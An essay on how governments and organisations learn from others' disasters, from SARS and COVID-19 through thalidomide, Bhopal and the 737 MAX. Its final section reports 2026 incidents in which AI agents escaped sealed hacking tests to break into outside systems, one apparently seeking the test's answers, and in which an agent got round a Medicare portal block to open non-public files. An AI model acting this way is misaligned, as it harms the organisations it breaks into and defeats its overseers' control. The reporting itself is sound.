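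By early March there was good evidence that governments could slow the virus. China's reported cases had fallen sharply, and Singapore, which had one of the earliest outbreaks outside China, still had only about 100 known cases. Sceptics could doubt China's figures or suspect that Singapore had only delayed its epidemic. South Korea's example was harder to dismiss because the country had a large outbreak, published detailed figures and reduced new cases without a national lockdown.

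Britain first tried to contain the virus by isolating early cases and tracing their contacts, and planned to move to a "delay" phase once it was spreading widely, as the BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* recounts. Because officials expected containment to fail, they had little reason to build the capacity that might have prolonged it. Limited testing also hid the failure. On 12 March the government stopped routine testing in the community, and by the next day it was clear that Britain had several times more cases than scientists had estimated, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*.

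Hallett finds that by then a lockdown had become unavoidable, though earlier restrictions might have shortened it or made it unnecessary. She says a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by about 23,000, or 48%. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the Office for Statistics Regulation objects that her summary presents a model's estimate with too much certainty. The regulator also confirmed with the modeller, Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London, that in his model both the advice of 16 March and the lockdown came a week earlier. The estimate is therefore better evidence for acting early in general than for locking down early.

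### Masks

Western officials gave two main reasons for discouraging the public from wearing masks: they thought the evidence was weak, and they wanted to save supplies for health workers. On 29 February the American surgeon general told people to stop buying masks, saying that masks did not protect the general public and that hospitals needed them.

The evidence for masks was weak. In its 2019 guidance on pandemic influenza, WHO found no proof from trials that masks reduced transmission in the community. But it still conditionally recommended them for healthy people in a severe pandemic, because they could plausibly help and were unlikely to do much harm.

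Some evidence for masks also came from SARS itself. *Risk Factors for SARS among Persons without Known Contact with SARS Patients, Beijing, China* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2004) compared people who had caught SARS from an unknown source with people who had not caught it. People who always wore a mask outside had about 70% lower risk than those who never did. Mask wearers were probably more careful in other ways too, so masks may have accounted for only part of the difference.

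The United States began recommending cloth face coverings on 3 April, and England made masks compulsory in shops on 24 July. *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022) later reported the best trial, which covered 600 Bangladeshi villages and compared those where masks were promoted with the rest. Promotion raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42%. In villages that received surgical masks, about 11% fewer people had symptoms and a blood test confirming infection. The effect of cloth masks was unclear.

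An effect of that size would not have contained COVID-19, though it might have been larger if nearly everyone had worn a mask. Western officials were right about the trials and the shortage, but they mistakenly treated a lack of proof as a reason to advise against a cheap precaution. The shortage was a good reason to ration masks, as Taiwan did, and to tell people plainly why hospitals came first.

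### What the public would accept

Many Western advisers doubted that people in a democracy would tolerate China's measures. Ferguson told The Times in December 2020 that he and his colleagues had thought a lockdown like China's impossible in Europe until Italy imposed one. Some officials also worried that people would tire of restrictions if they began too soon. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) criticises the government's fragmented handling of advice on this "behavioural fatigue", which left it unclear who was accountable for that advice.

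The doubts about a Chinese-style lockdown were reasonable in January, because no democracy had recently confined tens of millions of people to their homes. But Taiwan and South Korea were also democracies, and their measures were much less demanding for most people.

Canada had also shown in 2003 that a Western public would accept quarantine. Svoboda, Henry and colleagues (2004) report that Toronto officials identified about 23,000 contacts who needed to quarantine during the SARS outbreak, and that nearly all of them did so without a legal order. This suggests that officials in early 2020 could have tried asking people to quarantine, although Toronto's outbreak was short and frightening, so it does not prove that people would comply for a year.

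People in Western countries then accepted far stricter rules than contact tracing. Britain's "Stay at Home" campaign was so effective that it may have kept some sick people away from hospital, according to the inquiry. Compliance later fell, which the inquiry attributes partly to confusing rules and alleged rule-breaking by ministers and their advisers.

### Whether the lessons of SARS would have misled

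The most serious objection to blaming Western governments is that COVID-19 spreads before people feel ill. A country that had copied the response to SARS might therefore have relied on temperature checks and isolated only people with symptoms.

Official minutes released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) record Whitty telling ministers that SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, saw no strong scientific reason to screen people by symptoms or temperature. The research on SARS supported this view, and even Taiwan did not rely on its fever scanners alone.

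Isolation could not contain COVID-19 alone, but it still helped. Suppose that it prevents 70% of the transmission from people with symptoms. With the estimates for COVID-19 (an R₀ of 2.19 and 53% presymptomatic transmission), the formula of Fraser and colleagues gives

R = 2.19 × [1 − 0.7 × 0.47] ≈ 1.47

Each case still infects about one and a half others. Other measures, such as quarantining contacts, distancing and masks, would have to prevent about a third of the remaining infections to make the outbreak shrink. If R₀ were 3, the top of the range in the British planning note, they would have to prevent about half.

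That is difficult but possible, as several countries showed in 2020. Several lessons of SARS still held. Laboratories mattered even more than in 2003, because a test can find infected people who feel well. Contact tracing still worked if tracers moved quickly. Early action also mattered more, since a team that can trace the contacts of 50 patients in a day cannot do so for 5,000.

Waiting for symptoms before isolating people was the lesson that failed. Governments had reason to question it by early February, when SAGE, the UK government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, asked for a paper on asymptomatic transmission. They could not yet know how common such transmission was, but quarantining contacts made sense whether it was common or rare.

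### Why Italy changed minds

Western governments seem to have learned more from two weeks of Italy's outbreak than from two months of outbreaks in Asia. Spain ordered a lockdown on 14 March, five days after Italy announced its own, and France followed on 17 March.

In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) studied this wave of restrictions among the mostly wealthy members of the OECD. About 80% of these countries adopted the same measures within two weeks in March, although their outbreaks and health systems differed widely. Their decisions depended heavily on what other governments had already done, especially those in the same region. More democratic countries were slower to act but more influenced by what other countries did.

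Neighbouring countries share travellers as well as political traditions, so some governments may have acted at about the same time because they faced the same danger, rather than because they copied each other. Controlling for known cases cannot fully rule this out, because countries were testing so little. Ferguson's recollection is more direct evidence of copying, at least among British advisers. By his account, Italy changed their idea of what a European government could do.

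Britain also looked to others when deciding whether to give up containment. Pym writes in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment* that, according to Hallett's report, Whitty did not want the country to be the first to abandon it and preferred to wait for WHO. The wish to stay in step with others could therefore delay a decision as well as speed one up.

Italy was also a more informative example than Wuhan in some respects. It showed a wealthy European health system running out of intensive care beds, and its figures did not come from a government with a record of concealing outbreaks. But by the time Italy's crisis was this clear, the virus was already spreading widely elsewhere in Europe. Neighbouring countries could copy Italy's lockdown quickly, but a testing system like South Korea's would have taken them weeks to build. A government that waits for a similar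 country to suffer first may be convinced too late to use less disruptive measures.

### After the first wave

The lockdowns gave Western countries another chance to adopt the controls that had worked in Asia. By June 2020, Britain and the European Union averaged about ten new confirmed cases per million people a day, or fewer than 700 a day in a country of Britain's size. In *Reasons for Asia-Pacific Success in suppressing COVID-19*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, Sachs (2021) asks why they did not then adopt those controls.

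Sachs compares 17 places in East Asia, Southeast Asia and Oceania with 30 in Europe and North America. In January 2021, the average death rate was 0.18 per million people a day in the first group and 7.6 in the second, a 42-fold difference. He agrees that experience of earlier epidemics helped the first group. But by then the second group had had a year to learn, so he looks for further causes.

One reason, Sachs argues, was that leaders mistakenly believed the only alternative to letting the virus spread was to close the economy. He also argues that Western publics were too individualistic and understood too little science. Surveys found that people in the Asia-Pacific countries wore masks earlier, feared the virus more and were more supportive of quarantine for air passengers. These countries averaged 38 on a 100-point scale of individualism, against 65 for the North Atlantic countries.

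The pattern is much weaker within each region. Australia and New Zealand scored 90 and 79 for individualism and had very few deaths. Portugal scored 27, the lowest of the North Atlantic countries, but in late January 2021 it had one of the highest death rates in the world. Sachs's North Atlantic group also leaves out Norway, which did well. His evidence on science education has a similar weakness, since Thailand's students scored poorly but the country had few deaths in 2020.

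Public attitudes may also have been partly a result of policy. People are more likely to support quarantine when they have seen it work, and to wear masks when officials give consistent advice. In the survey on contact tracing that Sachs cites, 25% of respondents in France and 21% in the United States and Germany said they would refuse to give information about their contacts, compared with 4% in Vietnam. Resistance was higher in the three Western countries, but most respondents there did not say they would refuse. Sachs calls his conclusions "merely suggestive".

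His claim that Western countries did not greatly expand testing is also too broad. Britain opened a national tracing service in May 2020 and reported capacity for about 500,000 tests a day by the end of October. But testing does little to stop transmission unless infected people and their contacts stay at home, and many in Britain did not.

The inquiry's account of that summer suggests that poor planning and political choices mattered more than culture. None of Britain's four governments had planned how to leave the first lockdown, and none gave enough thought to a second wave. England lifted most restrictions on 4 July despite advice that this was risky, while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland reopened more gradually. These differences within one country owe more to political choices than to individualism.

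### Prejudice or missing capacity

Prejudice may help explain why Western governments copied Italy quickly after neglecting Taiwan and South Korea. Sally Davies's charge of British exceptionalism fits this explanation, as does the readiness of European advisers to treat all of Asia's methods as if they were Wuhan's. Some officials probably assumed that a Western health system would cope better.

The documents only partly support prejudice as an explanation. SAGE followed Singapore's and Hong Kong's progress towards antibody tests, and the British planning note treated success in China as a serious possibility. In February, the lack of testing capacity mattered more than prejudice. Even an official who admired South Korea's testing could not have reproduced it without laboratories, trained staff and a fast way to approve tests. But Western governments had decided after SARS and MERS not to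 build that capacity, and prejudice may have influenced those decisions too.

Britain also responded slowly to warnings from closer to home. It waited three weeks after Italy sealed off its first towns before advising people to keep their distance. England delayed again in the autumn of 2020, despite the experience of its own first wave. When the Delta variant arrived in 2021, the inquiry finds, all four governments postponed their planned reopening because of what they had learned from earlier lockdowns. By then Britain had been through two deadly waves, and a government that needed that much direct experience to change course could have ignored Taiwan without being prejudiced.

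## When people and institutions do learn from others' disasters

Research suggests that banks, railways and surgeons learn from other people's failures, though mostly from those of close neighbours. Governments sometimes do too, even though Britain learned little from SARS. The United States twice passed major safety laws within two years of disasters that had happened almost entirely abroad.

### Surgeons who learned from colleagues

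The most detailed evidence concerns heart surgeons. KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, followed 71 surgeons in Massachusetts through 6,516 bypass operations between October 1999 and September 2009. The surgeons were using a new technique, which was difficult because they operated on a beating heart instead of stopping it first. An operation counted as a failure if the patient died in hospital, which happened in about 3% of cases.

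They then asked how the risk to each new patient depended on what had happened to earlier ones. Leaving out the control variables, their model is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = β₁S + β₂F + β₃S′ + β₄F′

Here p is the probability that the patient dies. S and F are the numbers of the surgeon's own earlier successes and failures, and S′ and F′ are the corresponding numbers for the other surgeons at the same hospital. A negative coefficient means that more experience of that kind was associated with fewer deaths. The full model also controls for the patient's age and illnesses, the date, and lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals.

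A surgeon's patients had about 3.5% lower odds of dying for each earlier death among colleagues' patients, and about 19% higher odds for each earlier death among the surgeon's own patients. Colleagues' successes made no detectable difference.

KC and colleagues explain this by the way people assign blame. Surgeons may blame their own failures on bad luck or a very sick patient and so see nothing to correct, but blame a colleague's failure on a mistake and take care not to repeat it. This is conjecture, because the study did not record what surgeons thought or knew about their colleagues' cases. A hospital might also change its procedures after several deaths, which would help every surgeon there.

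The result is weaker than its reputation suggests, because the benefit from colleagues' failures is statistically significant only at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%. The benefit also seems to have depended on the surgeon's own record. When KC and colleagues allowed for this, their estimates implied no benefit for a surgeon who had never lost a patient. For a surgeon who had lost five, they implied about 2% lower odds for each failure by a colleague.

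Harvard later found that Gino had committed research misconduct in four papers other than the surgeon study. She denies this. Many Co-Authors, a project by people who had published with her, then set out to record where the data in their joint papers came from.

### Why the surgeons do not contradict the SARS case

The surgeons seem to have done what British officials failed to do, but they had big advantages. They all performed the same operation, agreed on what counted as failure, and learned the result within days. A health ministry may face a dangerous new coronavirus once in ten years, and the outcome depends heavily on luck.

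A shared task and a clear measure were not enough. Surgeons at other Massachusetts hospitals had both, but their failures had no significant effect when KC and colleagues added them to their model. This does not prove that the effect was zero, but it suggests that contact mattered. A surgeon can ask a colleague at the same hospital what went wrong. *Coactive Vicarious Learning* (Myers, 2018) criticises earlier research for treating learning from others as one-way observation and neglecting the relationship between the people involved.

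Britain was spared a serious SARS outbreak in 2003. Its officials could read Singapore's and Toronto's results, but few had worked with the people who produced them. In 2016, participants in Exercise Alice still had basic questions about South Korea's MERS outbreak that a few days with Korean officials might have answered.

### Banks, railways and rockets

Distance matters in banking too. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, found that American banks were more likely to survive after other banks had got into trouble, and that failures in a bank's own local market helped more than failures elsewhere. This makes sense, because banks in the same market lend to similar customers and suffer from the same slumps.

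Banks also learned more from other banks that nearly failed than from those that did fail. A likely reason is that other banks could see what had saved the ones that recovered, as well as what had gone wrong. By the same reasoning, Singapore's successful containment of SARS should have been especially useful to other countries. Kim and Miner did not find this difference between near-failures and failures when the troubled institutions were thrifts (savings institutions), so it may not hold generally.

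Bank customers also seem to react to local failures. More than 400 American banks failed during the financial crisis that began in 2007. Lamers's *Depositor Discipline and Bank Failures in Local Markets During the Financial Crisis* found that depositors became more sensitive to their own bank's risk if other banks in the area had failed, and that the change lasted. News of the crisis had reached everyone, so ignorance can't explain why depositors in other areas reacted less.

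Even without direct contact, an organisation can learn from others' disasters when its own performance departs from what it aims for. *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes* (Dahlin and Baum, 2007) examined the accident costs of the largest American freight railways from 1975 to 2001. As a railway's accident rate moved away from the level it aimed for, it learned less from its own experience and more from that of other railways. A government that thinks its preparations are about right, as British officials did after the mild influenza pandemic of 2009, may likewise see little reason to study anyone else's.

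Almost two decades later, the same researchers studied these railways again and reported in *My Accident or Yours?* (Dahlin and Baum, 2025) that the companies learned more from other railways' accidents than from their own. Most railways did this with outside help, not just by watching each other. Agencies investigated accidents and recommended changes, and regulators turned some of the patterns they found into rules. Dahlin and Baum conclude that learning from failures is too important to leave to organisations alone.

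All these railways ran similar trains in one country under the same federal rules, so an agency could write one recommendation that suited them all. Nobody had comparable authority over the world's health ministries after SARS, although WHO gave plenty of advice.

In *Failing to learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied rocket launches around the world from 1957 to 2004 and found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes and forgot the lessons of failure more slowly. KC and colleagues point out that larger failures taught launch organisations more. They speculate that the managers responsible for larger failures may have been more likely to lose their jobs, leaving behind others who had watched the failure and could learn from it. If so, places that SARS struck had an advantage besides remembering the outbreak, because a large outbreak can discredit the officials and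 arrangements that failed in a way that a handful of imported cases does not.

People do not always learn most from failure. *When Success Is Rare and Competitive* (Lapré and Cravey, 2022) examined what Formula One drivers, most of whom rarely win, learn from winning races and from retiring from them. According to Vanderbilt University, where Lapré works, drivers learned from their own victories, their teammates' victories and failures of their cars, but not from their own driving mistakes. The last finding matches the surgeons' difficulty in learning from their own failures. The finding about teammates' victories suggests that where success is rare, it may be more useful to study than failure.

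### Reasons to think it could not happen here

KC and colleagues assume that people who blame others for an accident will try to avoid the same mistake. But people who blame others could also conclude that they would never have made that mistake. Richard Cook and David Woods, who study safety in complex workplaces, called this "distancing through differencing" in a 2006 book chapter of that name. It means dismissing someone else's accident by pointing to one's differences from the people involved.

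Their example is a chemical fire at a high-technology factory. It broke out during maintenance on a clean-room machine, and automatic systems put it out. The company then found that a very similar fire had happened earlier at one of its plants in another country. People at the factory had known about the earlier fire but had not changed how they worked, because they thought the overseas workers were less skilled and less careful.

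The second fire did not end this way of thinking. Workers on other shifts in the same part of the factory blamed it on the lower skills of the shift on duty. People can therefore distance themselves from an accident even when it happened to colleagues who had used the same machines a few hours earlier.

Some differences are real, and a good investigator has to ask about them, but Cook and Woods object to stopping there. Two plants can differ in many ways and still share the feature that caused the fire. A useful test is whether the difference would have changed the outcome. After SARS, a British official could truthfully have said that London had no markets selling live civet cats, but Toronto had none either, and the disease still reached it.

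The chapter shows that a warning can pass between people doing the same job at the same company and still change nothing. It covers only one factory, so it can't show how common the habit is.

### How governments choose their examples

Governments also have to decide which foreign experience to study. In his 1991 article *What is Lesson-Drawing?*, the political scientist Richard Rose defines a lesson as a conclusion about whether a programme used elsewhere would work at home. Policymakers can copy a programme, adapt it, combine parts of several, or just take inspiration from one. They can also decide to avoid what another country did.

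Rose argued that policymakers usually follow routine and look abroad only when they become dissatisfied with what they have. That fits South Korea, which copied the American power to approve tests in an emergency only after MERS had exposed its own weaknesses. It also fits the railways that looked to others when their accident rates missed their targets. In a spared country, nothing has gone wrong at home to cause that dissatisfaction.

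Rose also stressed that a lesson is easier to adopt when it requires a small change with a clear effect, and when the borrower has similar institutions and resources. A fever scanner meets these conditions better than a national tracing service does. Spared governments may therefore tend to copy the parts of a response that are easiest to adopt, which are not always the most useful.

Chile moved its workers into private pension accounts in 1981, and Peru, Argentina, Bolivia and several other countries adopted versions of the system in the 1990s. Kurt Weyland's *Bounded Rationality and Policy Diffusion* (2007) argues that officials adopted Chile's model without searching the world for the best one. In his account, they noticed Chile because it was nearby and its reform was bold, drew strong conclusions from a few good years, and made few changes to the original design.

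This kind of copying can spread mistakes as easily as good ideas. Argentina moved its private pension accounts back into the state system in 2008, and Bolivia passed a law to do the same in 2010. Weyland's account also fits Europe in March 2020. Governments copied Italy, which was close and vivid, more readily than South Korea, whose most useful work took place in laboratories.

### Thalidomide

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, many of them born with severely shortened limbs. Doctors in West Germany and Australia identified the cause in 1961, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug that November.

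The United States had not approved the drug by then. The American company Richardson-Merrell had applied in September 1960, but Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence of safety. She became more suspicious after a letter in the *British Medical Journal* described nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for a long time. This warning from abroad helped protect Americans before anyone had linked thalidomide to birth defects, because Kelsey was already reviewing the application and had the power to refuse it.

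The United States did not escape entirely. Richardson-Merrell had given more than two million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors for what it called clinical trials, and officials later identified 17 affected children. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story on its front page. That October, Congress passed a law that required companies to prove a drug worked before selling it and tightened the rules on testing drugs on people.

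The law did not closely match the disaster, because it required proof of effectiveness and thalidomide was an effective sedative. The FDA could already reject unsafe drugs under a 1938 law, which Congress passed after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 Americans. The effectiveness requirement had other origins. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because of its prices, and his bill was in trouble until the thalidomide story broke. *Reputation and Power* (2010), Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, also shows that the agency's reviewers had begun to weigh effectiveness years earlier.

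Europe's thalidomide disaster contributed mostly alarm to the American drug law of 1962. Kefauver and the FDA supplied the law's contents. Because alarm fades quickly, the bill might well have failed again if it had not been ready. Britain suffered more than the United States, with hundreds of affected children, but was slower to legislate. It set up a voluntary system for checking new drugs in 1963 and did not pass a comprehensive law until 1968.

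### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, a toxic gas called methyl isocyanate escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. An Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide ran the plant. Union Carbide made the same chemical at a plant in Institute, West Virginia, so Americans had an obvious reason to ask whether a similar leak could happen there.

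It partly did eight months later, in August 1985, when a leak of other chemicals at Institute sent about 135 people to hospital. Nobody died, but the leak made it difficult to blame Bhopal only on Indian conditions.

Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986. It required companies to tell local emergency planners which dangerous chemicals they kept, and required many factories to publish how much of each toxic substance they released every year. As with thalidomide, campaigners already had a proposal. Unions and environmental groups had pressed for the "right to know" for years, and several states and cities had passed such laws before Bhopal.

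Within two years of Bhopal, the United States required factories to disclose which dangerous chemicals they stored, but changing how factories handled them took longer. A federal rule on managing the most dangerous chemical processes came only in 1992, after an explosion at a Texas plant killed 23 workers in 1989. The Institute plant, the American factory most like the one in Bhopal, went on storing methyl isocyanate. In 2008 an explosion there killed two workers and threw debris close to a tank of the chemical. Bayer, which then owned the plant, stopped using methyl isocyanate there in 2011, a quarter of a century after the disclosure law.

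### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had led software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not described this software in the pilots' manuals.

Almost every condition that could help one country learn from another's disaster was present. American airlines flew the same model, the United States had certified it, and American investigators took part in the Indonesian inquiry. Nine days after the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

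An internal FAA analysis from December 2018, which a US House committee made public a year later, estimated that without a permanent fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. FAA officials judged that the instructions reduced the risk enough for the time being. On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, the European Union on 12 March and the United States on 13 March.

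Distancing through differencing, in which people discount an accident by focusing on how they differ from those involved, played some part. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and many commentators blamed its maintenance and its pilots. Even after the second crash, a senior Republican on the House transport committee said that pilots trained in the United States would have coped. But Indonesian investigators traced the faulty sensor to a repair shop in Florida. In September 2019, American accident investigators criticised Boeing for assuming that pilots would react correctly even with several alarms going off at once.

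But prejudice against foreign pilots is not the whole explanation, because Indonesia did not ground the plane after the first crash either. It inspected its other planes of the same type and let them fly. Information about the crash reached other countries within days, but regulators everywhere were relying on the same mistaken assessment of the risk by Boeing and the FAA.

### Routine accident reports

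Aviation is usually better at learning from others' disasters. An annex to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international flying, sets out how countries should investigate accidents. The country where a plane crashes leads the inquiry, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated it may take part. The stated purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators should send out a preliminary report within 30 days, and a country that receives a safety recommendation should reply within 90 days. Proposals for investigating AI incidents often borrow from this system.

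In January 2008 a British Airways Boeing 777 lost power in both engines just before landing at Heathrow and hit the ground short of the runway. Everyone survived. British investigators worked with Boeing, the engine maker Rolls-Royce and their American counterparts, and traced the probable cause to ice that had blocked the flow of fuel in each engine. That September the FAA required pilots of American 777s with the same engines to follow new procedures.

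In November 2008 one engine on a Delta Air Lines 777 lost power over Montana for the same reason. The crew recovered and flew on. American investigators then pressed for a redesigned part, which regulators required airlines to install.

The 777 case resembles that of the 737 MAX. In both, regulators first relied on pilots to manage a defect while engineers worked on a permanent fix, and the defect reappeared within months. The Delta 777 had a second engine that worked, whereas the crew of the Ethiopian 737 MAX had only minutes to regain control. The system for sharing lessons was much the same in both cases, so its better record with the 777 was partly luck.

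The system also has gaps, since many countries publish their final reports late or not at all. But learning a lesson doesn't depend on attention from the press or politicians, because someone has to write the lesson down and someone else has to respond to it, and both do this even when nobody has died.

### Five conditions, tested against SARS

The studies and cases suggest that five conditions help a country learn from a disaster elsewhere: its people use the same product, it has had a near miss of its own, investigators publish what happened, an institution is required to respond, and an organised public demands action. The columns show how far each condition held in the country that was watching.

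| | Thalidomide: United States | Bhopal: United States | Lion Air: United States | 777 at Heathrow: United States | SARS: Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same product in use** | Yes, as trial tablets | Yes | Yes | Yes | No; the virus had gone |
| **Local near miss** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Four imported cases, with no spread |
| **Open investigation** | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
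| **Body that must respond** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Organised public** | Press and senators | Yes | Not until the second crash | No | No |
| **What changed** | New drug law | Disclosure law | Instructions to pilots, but no grounding | New procedures, then a new part | Plans, but little capacity |

The first condition explains a good deal about SARS. American parents could check their medicine cabinets for thalidomide, and people in West Virginia could see the chemical works, but by the end of July 2003 the SARS virus was no longer spreading anywhere. The crowded emergency departments where one undiagnosed patient could infect dozens of people remained in use. British and South Korean hospitals also had crowded emergency departments, but they looked like ordinary hospitals rather than a dangerous product.

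A near miss helps only if people recognise it as one. Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018), in *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, call a good outcome from a faulty process a "spurious success". Such outcomes make learning harder because they look like proof that the process works. (Their review also reverses one of the surgeons' results, saying that surgeons improved after their own failures.) The imported SARS cases in Britain and South Korea were probably in part spurious successes, because no heavy spreader had tested the hospitals. The American thalidomide case was different because everyone could see that one reviewer had kept the drug from thousands of families.

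The investigation of SARS was open enough to meet the third condition well, but British planners still did not build the capacity to trace thousands of contacts, so open investigation is not enough.

The lack of a body that was required to respond seems more important. No government had to explain, within 90 days or at any later time, which parts of WHO's SARS advice it would carry out. No one was responsible for the 12 actions from Exercise Alice. Requiring a body to respond is not always enough, though. In the case of the 737 MAX, the FAA had a duty to act and acted quickly, but the measure it chose was too weak.

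An organised public mattered most where a country needed a new law. Regulators could order technical changes to the 777 without a public campaign. Expanding contact tracing in Britain would have required ministers to fund it every year, and hardly anyone outside the health service was asking them to. Campaigners also need a proposal that is ready to use. The specialists who wanted more tracers and isolation beds after SARS had one, but they had no hearings like Kefauver's and no front-page story.

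These comparisons are only suggestive, because with five conditions and five hand-picked cases, almost any pattern can be made to look convincing. The three cases with the fullest response all had a local near miss and the 737 MAX case did not, but someone else might classify the cases differently or choose others. The two American laws are famous because Congress passed them. Foreign disasters that did not change American law would make a fairer comparison, but they are harder to find.

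The railway evidence comes closer to a proper test, because Dahlin and Baum followed the largest companies for 27 years instead of picking memorable accidents. Their results support having outsiders investigate accidents and a regulator that can act on the findings. But a freight company in Nebraska can learn from a derailment in Ohio more easily than a health ministry can learn from another continent about a disease its own doctors have barely seen.

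## How AI incidents have passed between companies and countries

The companies that build the most advanced AI have some of the advantages that the Massachusetts surgeons had. There are few such companies, they test similar systems in similar ways, and some hire the same contractors. In 2026 several of them had the same kind of accident. Their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser, got into other organisations' computers without permission. As far as anyone knows, the harm was small, but the dates show fairly precisely who learned what from whom.

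### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Between 11 and 13 July, agents run by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents left the sealed test environment to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published a warning on 16 July. Scientific American reported that Hugging Face still did not know at that point whose model was responsible.

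OpenAI's security staff had also noticed something odd. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that they asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials, learned that it had already done so, and so discovered that OpenAI's own agents were the attackers. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July.

Anthropic, the rival developer of the Claude models, began checking its own tests two days later. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI's announcement prompted the check. On the first day, staff found signs that Claude had reached the internet and stopped all hacking tests. By the next day they had identified three break-ins, the earliest from April, among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations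 it managed to reach at first had noticed anything.

This is vicarious learning at its fastest. Anthropic changed what it did within two days of reading about a competitor's accident.

Anthropic also distinguished between the two cases. OpenAI's models had escaped through a flaw nobody knew about, whereas Claude had used a connection that someone had left open by mistake. Anthropic's newest model had stopped once it identified a target as real, though an older one had carried on. These differences matter, but Anthropic started by asking whether any of its models could have reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be sealed. That question was broad enough to reveal a different fault with the same result. If Anthropic had started from the differences, it might have decided that it had no reason to look.

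The lesson was also easy to apply. Anthropic already had the records, needed nobody's permission to read them, and could finish the first search in two days. A health ministry that took SARS equally seriously would have needed years of funding for contact tracers.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was slower to apply the same lesson. On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement had publicly warned of the risk, it began a riskier kind of hacking test, with live internet access. It allowed this access deliberately to make the conditions realistic, but did not tell the agents what they could and could not do online. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute identified 19 events in which models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the limits of the test. The institute's monitoring, which was better than the developers', detected the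 activity on 28 July, and staff contained it within about an hour.

### One contractor, four developers

All three of Anthropic's break-ins involved tests run with Irregular, a security company with offices in Israel and the United States. Irregular's test environment should have had no internet connection, but a configuration error left one open. Anthropic says neither company knew until its review.

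Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. Two days later Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had escaped from the same environment and broken into a real website. So OpenAI seems to have learned of another accident involving its models because a competitor had read about the first. Irregular told the other developers at about the same time, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

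The developers then behaved very differently. Meta confirmed its case in early August, after the news site The Information had reported it (Fortune, 2026). After a Wall Street Journal report, Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

| Incident | When it happened | Developer knew | Public knew | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | by 21 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
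| Anthropic, tests with Irregular | from April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, tests with Irregular | unclear | 29 July | 4 August | OpenAI |
| Meta, tests with Irregular | unclear | late July | early August | press report |
| Google, tests with Irregular | May | by late July | 18 September | press report |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | by 12 August | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |

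Google said it did not need to announce its case because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Gemini had stopped by itself each time, and Google says it made sure the three companies knew. Irregular had already warned its other clients, so Google's silence probably did them little harm.

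Outsiders were worse off because they could not see how common the problem was. By the end of July, Irregular had told every developer involved, and at least four of them had the same problem. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, fairly interpreting what was public, told clients that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Governments spared by SARS in 2003 at least had WHO's running count of cases in each country, but nobody published a similar count for AI.

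### The Medicare portal

The clearest delay came in Australia. In June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when a statistics portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information. The agent got around the block and opened non-public files. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government later tabled in parliament, show what happened next. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates:

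- 19 June: the agent enters the portal.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- 11 September: the agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: they confirm that the portal has a security flaw.
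- 19 September: the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out.

OpenAI did not detect the breach for the first 54 days because nobody there was looking. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the company found it only through the large review of past activity that it began after the Hugging Face break-in. That break-in had led OpenAI to search for other incidents.

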